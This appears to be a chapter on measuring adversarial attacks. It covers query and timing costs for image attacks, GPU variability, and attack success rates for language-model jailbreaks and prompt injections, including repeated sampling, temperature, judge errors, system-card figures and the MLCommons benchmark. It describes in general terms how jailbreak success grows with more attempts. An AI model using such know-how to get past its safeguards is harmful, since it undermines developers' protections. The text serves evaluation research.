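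| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Mean queries over successes | 1,444 | 300 |
| Total queries, including failures | 18,000 | 26,500 |
| Total queries per success | 2,000 | 5,300 |

Attack B was slower than the other attack on every picture where both succeeded, and it used more queries in total for fewer successes. The mean over successes still makes it look almost five times as efficient.

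Dividing total queries by successes puts the attacks in the right order, but the result still depends on the query limit. With a limit of 500, attack A would also have broken only the five easy pictures. A plot of success rate against queries shows the success rate at every limit up to the largest tested. The area above that curve, up to a limit Q, equals the mean of min(q, Q), where q is the number of queries a picture needs and failures count as Q.

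The average query count should cover only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. If natural errors count as successes after zero or one query, they lower the average and make every attack on an inaccurate model look more efficient than it is.

### Restarts, searches and tuning

Iterations, restarts and target labels multiply the number of passes an attack makes. An attack with 100 iterations, five restarts and nine target labels can make 4,500 forward passes per picture, and a search over ten values of ε can raise that to 45,000. To fit Carlini and Wagner's attack into AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes, Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both its runs and its search for the best setting.

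Tuning an attack can easily take more computation than the evaluation itself. If a team tries 20 step sizes on 100 pictures with 1,000 passes each, it uses two million passes before the main run, which needs only one million (1,000 passes for each of 1,000 pictures). If the team reports only the main run, it leaves out two-thirds of its computation.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that, to choose the attacks for their ensembles, they first had to run the whole pool on 17 defenses. For most attacks, this meant a basic run, nine targeted runs and five restarts, each with up to 1,000 queries, for a total of up to 15,000 queries per picture on each defense. People who reuse the finished ensembles don't have to repeat this work, so it makes sense to report it separately from the 12,000 queries of an evaluation.

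### What else a clock measures

Two groups can run the same attack with the same number of passes and get very different times. Much of the difference comes from choices in the code.

*Batch size.* A GPU does many calculations at once, and a small batch leaves part of it unused. Until the GPU is full, doubling the batch may barely increase the running time. An attack that needs more memory per picture may have to use smaller batches, which slows it down in a way that pass counts do not show.

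Many GPUs calculate much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. But 16-bit precision can round small gradients to zero, so a faster run may be a weaker attack.

*Loading and compilation.* Reading images from disk takes time that isn't part of the attack. Some software also compiles the model or tests several ways of running it during the first few batches. On a short run, this preparation can take longer than the attack.

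A program that times work on a GPU has to make the CPU wait for the GPU to finish (*synchronize*) before it reads the clock. Programs usually hand work to the GPU and carry on without waiting, so an earlier reading may measure only the time needed to hand over the work. For example, if a program takes 10 milliseconds to queue calculations that keep the GPU busy for 300, a timer that stops too early shows 10 milliseconds. The other 290 may be counted in the time of whatever runs next.

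A team can control all of these by using the same settings for every attack. The GPU is harder to control, even when a paper names its exact model.

### Differences between identical GPUs

Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, timed the same calculations on more than 90% of the GPUs in five large US clusters, each with a single GPU model. Times varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%, depending on the calculation. Some GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU on a large matrix multiplication.

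Sinha and colleagues calculated the 8% by dividing the distance between the ends of the whiskers in a box plot of the times by the median. This excludes outliers, which they defined as any times beyond the whiskers. If the times are normally distributed, the box is about 1.35 standard deviations long and the whiskers span four box lengths, or 5.4 standard deviations. A range of 8% therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%.

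The 8% figure comes mainly from matrix multiplication, which the researchers ran on every cluster. On one cluster, they also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, because training is closer to what an attack does. Training times varied by 14% on one GPU and by 22% on four GPUs that had to wait for each other. Times for PageRank, a calculation limited by memory speed, varied by only 1%.

Power limits explain much of the variation in matrix multiplication times. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, and some chips reach that limit at lower speeds than others because of small manufacturing differences. Sinha and colleagues compared two GPUs that both ran at about 44°C and drew nearly the same power. One settled at 1,440 MHz and the other at 1,327 MHz, and their times differed by 8%.

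Heat also affects running time. In *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025), eight identical GPUs in one server were given the same work, and one of the hotter ones took 5–10% longer on some calculations. Running times measured on different GPUs in the same machine can therefore differ even when the work is the same.

Later studies found similar variation on newer hardware. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in three generations of Meta's training clusters. Times varied by 1.64% to 14.04% across GPUs, depending on the hardware and the matrices. When they repeated each calculation 1,000 times on one typical GPU, times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) found less variation on three clusters at a German computing centre, where performance differed by up to 5% between identical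 parts and by at most 1% on the same part. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a time-based result will reproduce exactly, even on healthy hardware.

Users seldom choose their GPU; a program called a scheduler usually assigns it. Jain, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that almost all the schedulers they reviewed treat GPUs of the same model as equally fast. Two attacks submitted a minute apart may therefore run on GPUs whose speeds differ by several percent, and readers can't tell this from the logs unless the program records which GPU it used.

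### Other jobs on the same GPU

None of the variation that Sinha and colleagues measured came from other people's work on the same GPU, because they had each machine to themselves. Sharing a GPU can have a much larger effect. Elvinger and colleagues ran pairs of programs together on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, and compared the times with those of each program alone:

| What shared the GPU | Effect |
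|---|---|
| Two copies of a program that mostly multiplies numbers | Each took 1.73 times as long |
| A multiplying program and one that copies data | The copying took twice as long |
| Two copying programs competing for the same cache | Up to 2.15 times as long |
| A language model and a copying program on separate processors of the GPU | The model took up to 1.3 times as long |
| A language model and a program that only waits | The model's time per word fragment rose from 7.5 to 16.6 milliseconds |

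The waiting program did almost no calculation, but much of the language model's work had to wait for it to finish because it occupied space the model needed. The standard utilization figure for NVIDIA GPUs would not show such conflicts, because it measures only the share of time in which at least one program was active.

Elvinger and colleagues chose these pairs to stress particular parts of the GPU, so the slowdowns are examples of what can happen, not typical values. Many clusters also give each job a whole GPU. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a university cluster that does this, where the 219 GPUs used on average only 19.8% of their computing capacity. The paper proposes a scheduler that puts two jobs on one GPU when it predicts little interference. The scheduler needs no change to users' code, so an attack could run alone one time and beside another job the next,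 without any sign of this in its own program.

A paper that reports "We ran all attacks on an A100" should also state whether the attack had the whole GPU and whether other jobs used the same machine. Even jobs that never use the attack's GPU can delay image loading or heat up neighbouring GPUs.

### A fourfold gap in AttackBench

AttackBench includes run times measured on a shared cluster of V100 GPUs. Two of its best attacks on ImageNet models under ℓ∞ made exactly the same number of passes per picture, but one took almost four times as long. The slower one was Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD:

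| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD (AdvLib) | 1,000 | 990 | 334 s |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 1,000 | 990 | 1,294 s |

The number of passes cannot explain the gap. Ordinary differences between GPUs are also far too small, although a very slow outlier could account for part of it. The GPUs were in a shared cluster, so another user's job could have slowed BIM down, but BIM was also slower in separate runs. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, Foolbox's BIM took 1,252 seconds and AdvLib's APGD took 334, again with equal passes. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, BIM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282, even though BIM made one fewer forward pass and one fewer backward pass. To explain this pattern, other users' jobs would have had to slow BIM each time.

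The code is a more likely cause. AttackBench reruns these fixed-budget attacks to find the smallest ε that succeeds for each picture, so after the first run the pictures in a batch need different values of ε. Cinà and colleagues note that only AdvLib lets a fixed-budget attack use a separate ε for each picture. With other libraries, a program would have to split the batch into groups that share an ε and run them one after another. The number of passes per picture would stay the same, but the GPU would process many small batches instead of a few large ones.

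This explanation fits the results, but Cinà and colleagues do not report a test of it. A good first test would be to run both attacks at one fixed ε on the same GPU, because the gap should mostly disappear if the split batches cause it. Until then, the times are a reason to avoid this setup but not evidence that BIM is a slower method than APGD, since a version of BIM written for AdvLib might be just as fast.

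The table also shows why a paper has to say what its times cover. Cinà and colleagues call theirs total run times and used 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Attacking that many pictures in 334 seconds, at 1,990 passes per picture, would require about 30,000 passes a second. A forward pass through ResNet-50, one of the models tested, needs about 8 billion operations, and a V100 can do at most about 16 trillion a second at 32-bit precision, enough for roughly 2,000 passes. The times probably cover one batch of 32 pictures. If so, the ratio between the attacks is unchanged, but anyone using the figures to plan an evaluation of 5,000 pictures would underestimate the time by a factor of more than 150.

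### How often a 10% gap arises by chance

Claims of efficiency often rest on much smaller gaps. Suppose two attacks are equally fast, each runs once, and the times vary independently around the same average with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such times has a standard deviation of σ√2. If the times follow a bell curve, the chance of a gap of at least g in either direction is

$$P=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)\right),$$

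where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With an assumed σ of 8% and a gap of 10%, the value in the brackets is 10/11.3 = 0.88 and P is 38%. More than a third of such comparisons would show one attack at least 10% faster than the other, though neither is.

The result depends heavily on σ:

| Source of σ | σ | Chance of a gap of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, range of 8% | 1.5% | About 2 in a million |
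| ResNet-50 training on one GPU, range of 14% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50 training on four GPUs, range of 22% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Assumed value | 8% | 38% |

The ranges come from Sinha and colleagues, converted as above, and exclude outliers. On a reserved GPU in good condition, a 10% gap is therefore unlikely to be chance. On a GPU with other users, a standard deviation of 8% is easy to reach. If one run in ten overlaps with a job that makes it 30% slower, that alone gives a standard deviation of about 9%. Such times don't follow a bell curve, and two equally fast attacks would show a large gap whenever exactly one of the two runs was slowed, which would happen in 18% of comparisons.

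A single run of each attack is not enough to tell which of these situations applies. Repeated runs give an estimate of σ, and averaging them reduces the noise. With σ = 8%, each attack needs about ten independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Why repeats on one GPU are not enough

Those ten runs have to be independent, but runs on the same GPU are not. Sinha and colleagues found that slow GPUs stay slow. Of the ten slowest at matrix multiplication on one cluster, eight were also outliers when training ResNet-50. The results were consistent across days and times of day. Repeated runs on one GPU, which had a median variation of 0.44% on that cluster, usually varied far less than runs on different GPUs.

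Suppose attacks A and B both take 100 seconds on a typical GPU, but the scheduler runs A on a GPU that is 8% slower. Each attack runs 20 times on its GPU, with a standard deviation of half a second. The averages are about 108 and 100 seconds, with 95% intervals of only about ±0.2 seconds. The comparison looks extremely precise, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that A is the slower attack.

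A simple model shows what went wrong:

$$\log t = a_{\text{attack}}+g_{\text{GPU}}+e_{\text{run}}.$$

Here a is the effect of the attack, g is the effect of the GPU and e is the noise in one run. More repeats shrink the average of e but leave g unchanged. If both attacks run on the same GPU, g is the same for both and cancels when the evaluator subtracts one log time from the other.

The order of the runs matters too, because a GPU may slow down as it warms up. Suppose each run takes one second longer than the one before, starting at 100 seconds, and the two attacks are equally fast:

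| Order | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 100.5 s | 102.5 s |
| A, B, A, B | 101 s | 102 s |
| A, B, B, A | 101.5 s | 101.5 s |

Simple alternation halves the error, and reversing the order in every second pair removes it completely when the drift is steady.

One GPU is still not enough for a general claim. In the model above, a slow GPU slows both attacks by the same percentage, but this may not be true in practice. The speed of training ResNet-50 varied much more between GPUs than the speed of PageRank did, so Jain and colleagues give each GPU a separate speed score for each type of program. On a GPU with a low clock speed, an attack that spends its time on arithmetic may run 10% slower, while one that mostly moves data may barely slow down. Repeating the comparison on several GPUs shows whether the ratio of the attacks' running times stays the same.

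### A timing protocol

1. Decide what the time covers. A sensible choice is to start when the pictures are in the GPU's memory and stop when the final adversarial examples are ready, including restarts and any search over ε. Time data loading and compilation separately.
2. Use the same model, pictures, precision and stopping rule for both attacks. Either fix one batch size or find the fastest one for each attack, and say which.
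3. Reserve a whole GPU and, if possible, the whole machine. Ask the cluster's operators whether jobs can share GPUs, because the utilization figure will not settle it.
4. Record the GPU's model and serial number, its power limit, and the versions of the driver and libraries. Fix the clock speed if the cluster allows it. Sinha and colleagues lacked permission to do this on the large clusters, but found similar variation on a small one where they could.
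5. Run each attack once without recording the time. This gets compilation out of the way and lets the clock speed settle.
6. Make the CPU wait for the GPU before every reading of the timer.
7. Run the attacks in the order A, B, B, A, and repeat this block at least five times. Log the clock speed, temperature and power during each run.
8. Repeat everything on several GPUs, preferably in different machines.
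9. Calculate the ratio of the two times on each GPU, and use the spread of these ratios for the confidence interval.

Evaluators should set any rule for discarding runs before seeing the results. A good rule depends on the logs, for example "discard a block if another program used the GPU", and not on which attack was slower.

Here is a made-up result from five GPUs, with each time averaged over all the runs on that GPU:

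| GPU | Attack A | Attack B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 s | 100 s | 1.10 |
| 2 | 121 s | 108 s | 1.12 |
| 3 | 112 s | 103 s | 1.09 |
| 4 | 108 s | 97 s | 1.11 |
| 5 | 135 s | 120 s | 1.13 |

Attack A averages 117.2 seconds and the other attack averages 105.6. If the times are treated as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 27 seconds, so the comparison seems inconclusive. The ratio of the two attacks' times barely varies between GPUs, because each ratio compares times from the same GPU. Attack A takes 10.9% longer on average, with a 95% interval from 9.0% to 12.9%. The sample size for this interval is five, the number of GPUs, no matter how many times each attack ran on each GPU.

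### When elapsed time is still useful

Many papers don't need a careful timing study. If two attacks spend most of their time running the same model and differ only in how they choose the next step, counting passes through the model is enough to compare them. Elapsed time adds useful information in three situations.

If one attack takes 20 times as long as another on the same model of GPU, chip differences and most forms of sharing cannot explain the gap. Slow code still could, as the AttackBench example shows, even if the method itself is not slow. Ratios below about two need more care on shared GPUs, given the slowdowns that Elvinger and colleagues measured. A single comparison can be badly misleading even on reserved GPUs, since the slowest GPU in the ResNet-50 tests took 3.5 times as long as the median.

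Someone planning an evaluation needs to know whether it will take an hour or a month. AutoAttack makes about 9,800 queries for each image it fails to break, so if a model resisted attack on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the evaluation would take 490 million queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that is almost six days. Even if that speed were off by 50%, the evaluator would still choose to test a smaller sample.

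Pass counts leave out work done outside the target model, such as projections, sorting, image decoders or searches that run on the CPU. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, the original code for APGD made about 1,370 passes per picture and took 1,086 seconds, while the attack PDPGD made about 2,000 passes and took 339 seconds, so ranking them by passes alone would favour the slower attack. Cinà and colleagues attribute APGD's longer time to its original implementation and the added search over ε. For LTA, Shaar and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the time per picture for all the attacks they compare, measured on the same hardware, which is a reasonable way to include the time its decoder takes.

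The most informative report splits the time into work inside the target model and everything else. If two attacks make the same passes at the same batch size, their times inside the model should be about equal, and any remaining gap comes from the rest of the code. For the made-up comparison above, with made-up pass counts, the cost statement could read:

> Both attacks made 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per picture on all 1,000 pictures, with no early stopping. Tuning each attack took another 200,000 passes. For timing, each attack ran ten times on each of five reserved A100 GPUs in different machines, in A, B, B, A order. Attack A took 10.9% longer than attack B (95% interval 9.0–12.9%). Times cover one batch of 128 pictures at 32-bit precision and exclude data loading and compilation. Both attacks spent about 95 seconds inside the model on the median GPU.

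## Success rates for language models: attempts, prompts and judges

A language model takes text and returns text. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page. Papers on both kinds of attack report an attack success rate (ASR), which is harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier.

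Researchers have no agreed norm for measuring the size of a change to text. Counting changed words works poorly, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Most jailbreak tests therefore set no size limit, and their closest equivalent to a perturbation budget is the number of attempts.

Deciding whether an attack on a language model succeeded also takes judgement. Anyone can check a classifier's answer against the correct label, but a person or program, called the *judge*, has to decide whether a reply gives real help with a harmful request.

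A language model usually picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They compare an ASR to a survival rate in a medical trial. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that does not show the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

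On this view an ASR is an estimate of some underlying probability, and the evaluator has to say which one. That takes a definition of success s, a distribution 𝒟 of the harmful requests that matter, and the constraints on the attacker. With one attempt per request, the probability is

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P)),P)=1\,\big],$$

where P is a request, τ(P) is the attacked version of it and L is the model. A real test replaces s with a judge and 𝒟 with a finite list of prompts.

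Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the two underlying probabilities would bear on the claim. *Measurement validity* means that each ASR estimates its own probability well, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate judge. A larger sample reduces only random error, so it helps with neither condition.

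Running the same test on two systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing in both versions. A fair test can also require different prompts. For example, testing a system for Canada fairly requires different prompts in English and French, but the same definition of harm.

### One attempt or 392

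In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, GE, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older attack, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this comparison used one reply per prompt for GCG and 392 for GE, eight from each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising of GE's replies for the judge.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

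$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With p = 1%, that is 10% for ten tries, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392. An attack that almost never works can therefore have a near-perfect score if it gets enough attempts. A fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using candidates that it builds during its run anyway. (If GCG had won with its single reply, the unequal counts would not have mattered, since more attempts could only have extended its lead.)

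Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. One of these settings, temperature, controls how random the model's word choice is. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-attempt attack success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature.

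Two made-up models show how this can happen. The first always answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts and never answers the other 80. The second answers every prompt 20% of the time. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%, but over 49 independent attempts the ASR is still 20% for the first model and almost 100% for the second. Raising the temperature made Llama 2 behave more like the second model, because many prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally.

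Repeated sampling is itself a strong attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, against a baseline of one plain attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study had an ASR of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak with K attempts has to beat K plain attempts.

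Papers also use the same name for different rates. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which any version of an attack succeeds. The GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the ASR of the version that works best overall. The first rate can be much higher than the second when the versions succeed on different prompts. An attack's ASR on the prompts used to tune it may also be higher than its ASR on new prompts.

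### Testing independence on Claude Opus 4.5

Real attempts are not independent draws with one fixed chance of success. A *system card* is the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives these as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat attributes the same figures to coding, but further down the same article 4.7% appears as the model's ART score, and the coding results in the card are different:

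| Test | ASR at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported ASR | ASR if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Coding, standard | 0.7% | 200 | 17.5% | 75% |

("Extended thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers.)

The formula overestimates because some test cases are much harder than others. When the chance of success p varies between cases, averaging 1 − (1 − p)^K across them gives a lower rate than putting the average p into the formula. Suppose attacks never work on 37% of the ART cases and have a 7.5% chance per try on the rest. The ASR would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which almost exactly matches the reported rates. Other mixtures would also fit but give different rates for 1,000 attempts,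 so the 100-attempt rate can't be extrapolated either.

An adaptive attacker, who learns from failed attempts, raises the ASR faster. The coding tests used an adaptive attacker, and the reported rates were still far below those predicted by assuming independent attempts. A report should therefore give the measured ASR at several attempt counts, including the largest one tried.

The number of test cases matters as much as the number of attempts. In the card's computer-use tests, every ASR at 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth (28.6% is 4 of 14, and 92.9% is 13 of 14), so there were probably only 14 scenarios. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an ASR of 0%, which Anthropic describes as saturating the benchmark. If there were 14 scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for that result extends to about 22%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with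 them. This is probably a difference of one scenario and no evidence that the safeguards did harm.

### Attempts, scenarios and safeguards in system cards

An ASR can be a rate per attempt even when the attacker gets 100 attempts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per test environment against its browser agent, and reports an ASR of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This is a rate per attempt because the denominator is the number of attacks that the model encountered. If 35 of 2,500 attempts across 25 environments succeeded, the ASR would be 1.4% whether the successes were all in one environment or spread across all 25.

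The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 separates the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt from the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, according to VentureBeat. It also separates results with and without safeguards. In the browser tests with thinking on, safeguards lowered the ASR per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on known injection attacks against connectors and reports a "robustness score", for which higher is better. Even if GPT-5.5 scored 99.5%, that result would be hard to compare with Claude's 0.5% ASR, because the attacks and the attempts differ.

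Results for one product also vary widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, the ASR was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200.

The name of a model may not be enough to identify the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An attack success rate for one could be quite wrong for the other.

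### Prompts that are not harmful

An ASR can also be high because the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. When they sent each prompt once without any jailbreak, 31% counted as successes on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate was 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the prompts do not violate any reasonable version of those policies. One in the adult-content category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. Several of the ten asked whether the model *could* write campaign material, so a model could answer "yes, tell me more" without writing any. Chu and colleagues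 had reported an ASR above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that the models were failing to enforce an explicit ban.

The same problem affects comparisons between categories. If the prompts about crime are blunt and the ones about adult content are mild, the model will look weaker on adult content even if it treats equally serious requests the same way. Comparing categories is reasonable when both sets of prompts come from real use, since the rates then measure how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

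### What judge error does to the rate

Let the true success rate be α. A judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. The expected measured rate is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If the true success rate α is 10%, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 10% of failures gives an ASR of 9% + 9% = 18%. Half of the successes it counts are false, even though it labels 90% of the replies correctly. When successes are rare, the false-alarm rate applies to most replies, so even a low rate can add more false successes than there are real ones.

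False alarms also make systems look more alike. The same judge would give a system with a true rate of 2% an ASR of 11.6%. One system's true rate is five times the other's, but its measured rate is less than 1.6 times as high.

If the error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For an ASR of 18%, this recovers the 10%. But the estimate is sensitive to the FPR. It falls to 7.7% if the true FPR is 12% rather than 10%, and rises to 12.2% if the true FPR is 8%.

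A correction that uses one pair of error rates for every system can still mislead, because a judge may be better at reading one system's replies than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but its errors differ:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
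| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and reporting the judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal it.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one attack on two Claude models and scored it with two judges. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. They also noticed that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, which they rarely saw with other models.

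The attack can also influence the judge. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count some confused, made-up replies as successes, which favours any attack that tends to confuse the model. In their tests, one attack scored 0% on every model under a judge that looks for fixed phrases, but up to 43% on GPT models under their own judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that ASR falls as replies get longer. Extra text at the end of a harmful reply should seldom make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges make different errors on long replies.

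False alarms accumulate over attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failures and is applied to all 392 replies to a prompt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%, assuming its mistakes are independent. Mistakes on similar replies are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a test with many attempts still needs a judge with a very low false positive rate. The 83% that plain resampling achieved calls for caution for the same reason. Having a separate program pick one reply for the judge helps, unless the two programs make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues trained their two programs in the same way but on different data.

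A judge's errors may be acceptable if the evaluator only needs an upper limit on the ASR. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade its browser tests and reports that the model misses almost no successful attacks but may count some failed ones as successes. The resulting ASRs are more likely to be too high than too low. This is the safer error for a developer testing its own product, but not for someone comparing two products.

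### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tries to address several of these problems in one benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with openly available weights on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. Each model received every request in its original form and in versions altered by known jailbreaks. The team implemented 12 attacks but left one out of the results because the judge could not handle it.

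The judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* is how far the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply a violation. A reply that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it counts as a violation, though a judge that checks only for refusals might pass it.

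The main quantities are

$$\mathrm{BUR}=\frac{\text{violations on plain requests}}{\text{plain requests evaluated}},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{violations under attack}}{\text{attacked requests evaluated}},$$

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=(1-\mathrm{BUR})-(1-\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{BUR}.$$

The baseline unsafe-response rate (BUR) corresponds to a classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs. Across all models, BUR was 11.08% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.65%. The gap of 7.57 percentage points corresponds to a classifier's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy.

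The baseline changes how the results read:

| Hazard | BUR | ASR | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Violent crimes and sexual content have almost the same ASR. Only the baselines show that the models nearly always refused plain requests about violent crime and that jailbreaks removed much of that protection. However, the baselines do not describe ordinary use, because MLCommons chose the requests from those that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely and favoured the ones that most models had handled safely.

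The baseline sample is also small. With 24 requests and eight models, each hazard has 192 plain replies, so a rate of 1.56% represents only three replies. Even if the replies were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.5% to 4.5%.

Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they committed fewer violations under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Only recognizing the jailbreaks would be a sign of robustness, and the results do not show which explanations are correct.

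Readers also need the number of requests that changed in each direction, as with two attacks on the same pictures, because opposite changes can cancel out in the gap. The overall ASR also averages attacks of very different strength. The most effective category averaged 35.7%, while several others were between 12% and 15%. Counting a request as broken if any of the 11 attacks succeeds, as AutoAttack does for pictures, would avoid this averaging, but the baseline would then also need 11 plain attempts per request.

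### Can the benchmark's judge be trusted?

Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which few jailbreak studies do. The judge marked 16.4% of violating replies as safe and 37.9% of safe replies as violations. The researchers say both rates are above target.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark run. Whatever the true rate, the measured rate must lie between the FPR and the TPR, here 37.9% and 83.6%. Both overall rates and the rate for every hazard are far below that range, and putting the 18.65% into the correction formula gives an impossible true rate of −42%. The judge must have had a far lower FPR in the run than on the calibration set of 859 human-labelled replies. One likely reason is that the run contained a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Correcting an ASR requires human labels on a random sample of the replies used to calculate it.

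The human labels also have limits. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, and their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. One person labelled each of the remaining replies.

Pairing removes part of the judge's error. If TPR and FPR are the same with and without an attack, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{BUR}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_{\text{attack}}-\alpha_{\text{plain}}).$$

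If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the false positives cancel and the measured gap is the true gap scaled down. But Maple and colleagues report that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge. Suppose the true violation rate is 10% in both conditions and the judge always catches 90% of violations, but its false positive rate is 5% on plain requests and 15% under attack. The measured violation rates are then 13.5% and 22.5%, a nine-point gap that is larger than the benchmark's overall gap, even though safety hasn't changed.

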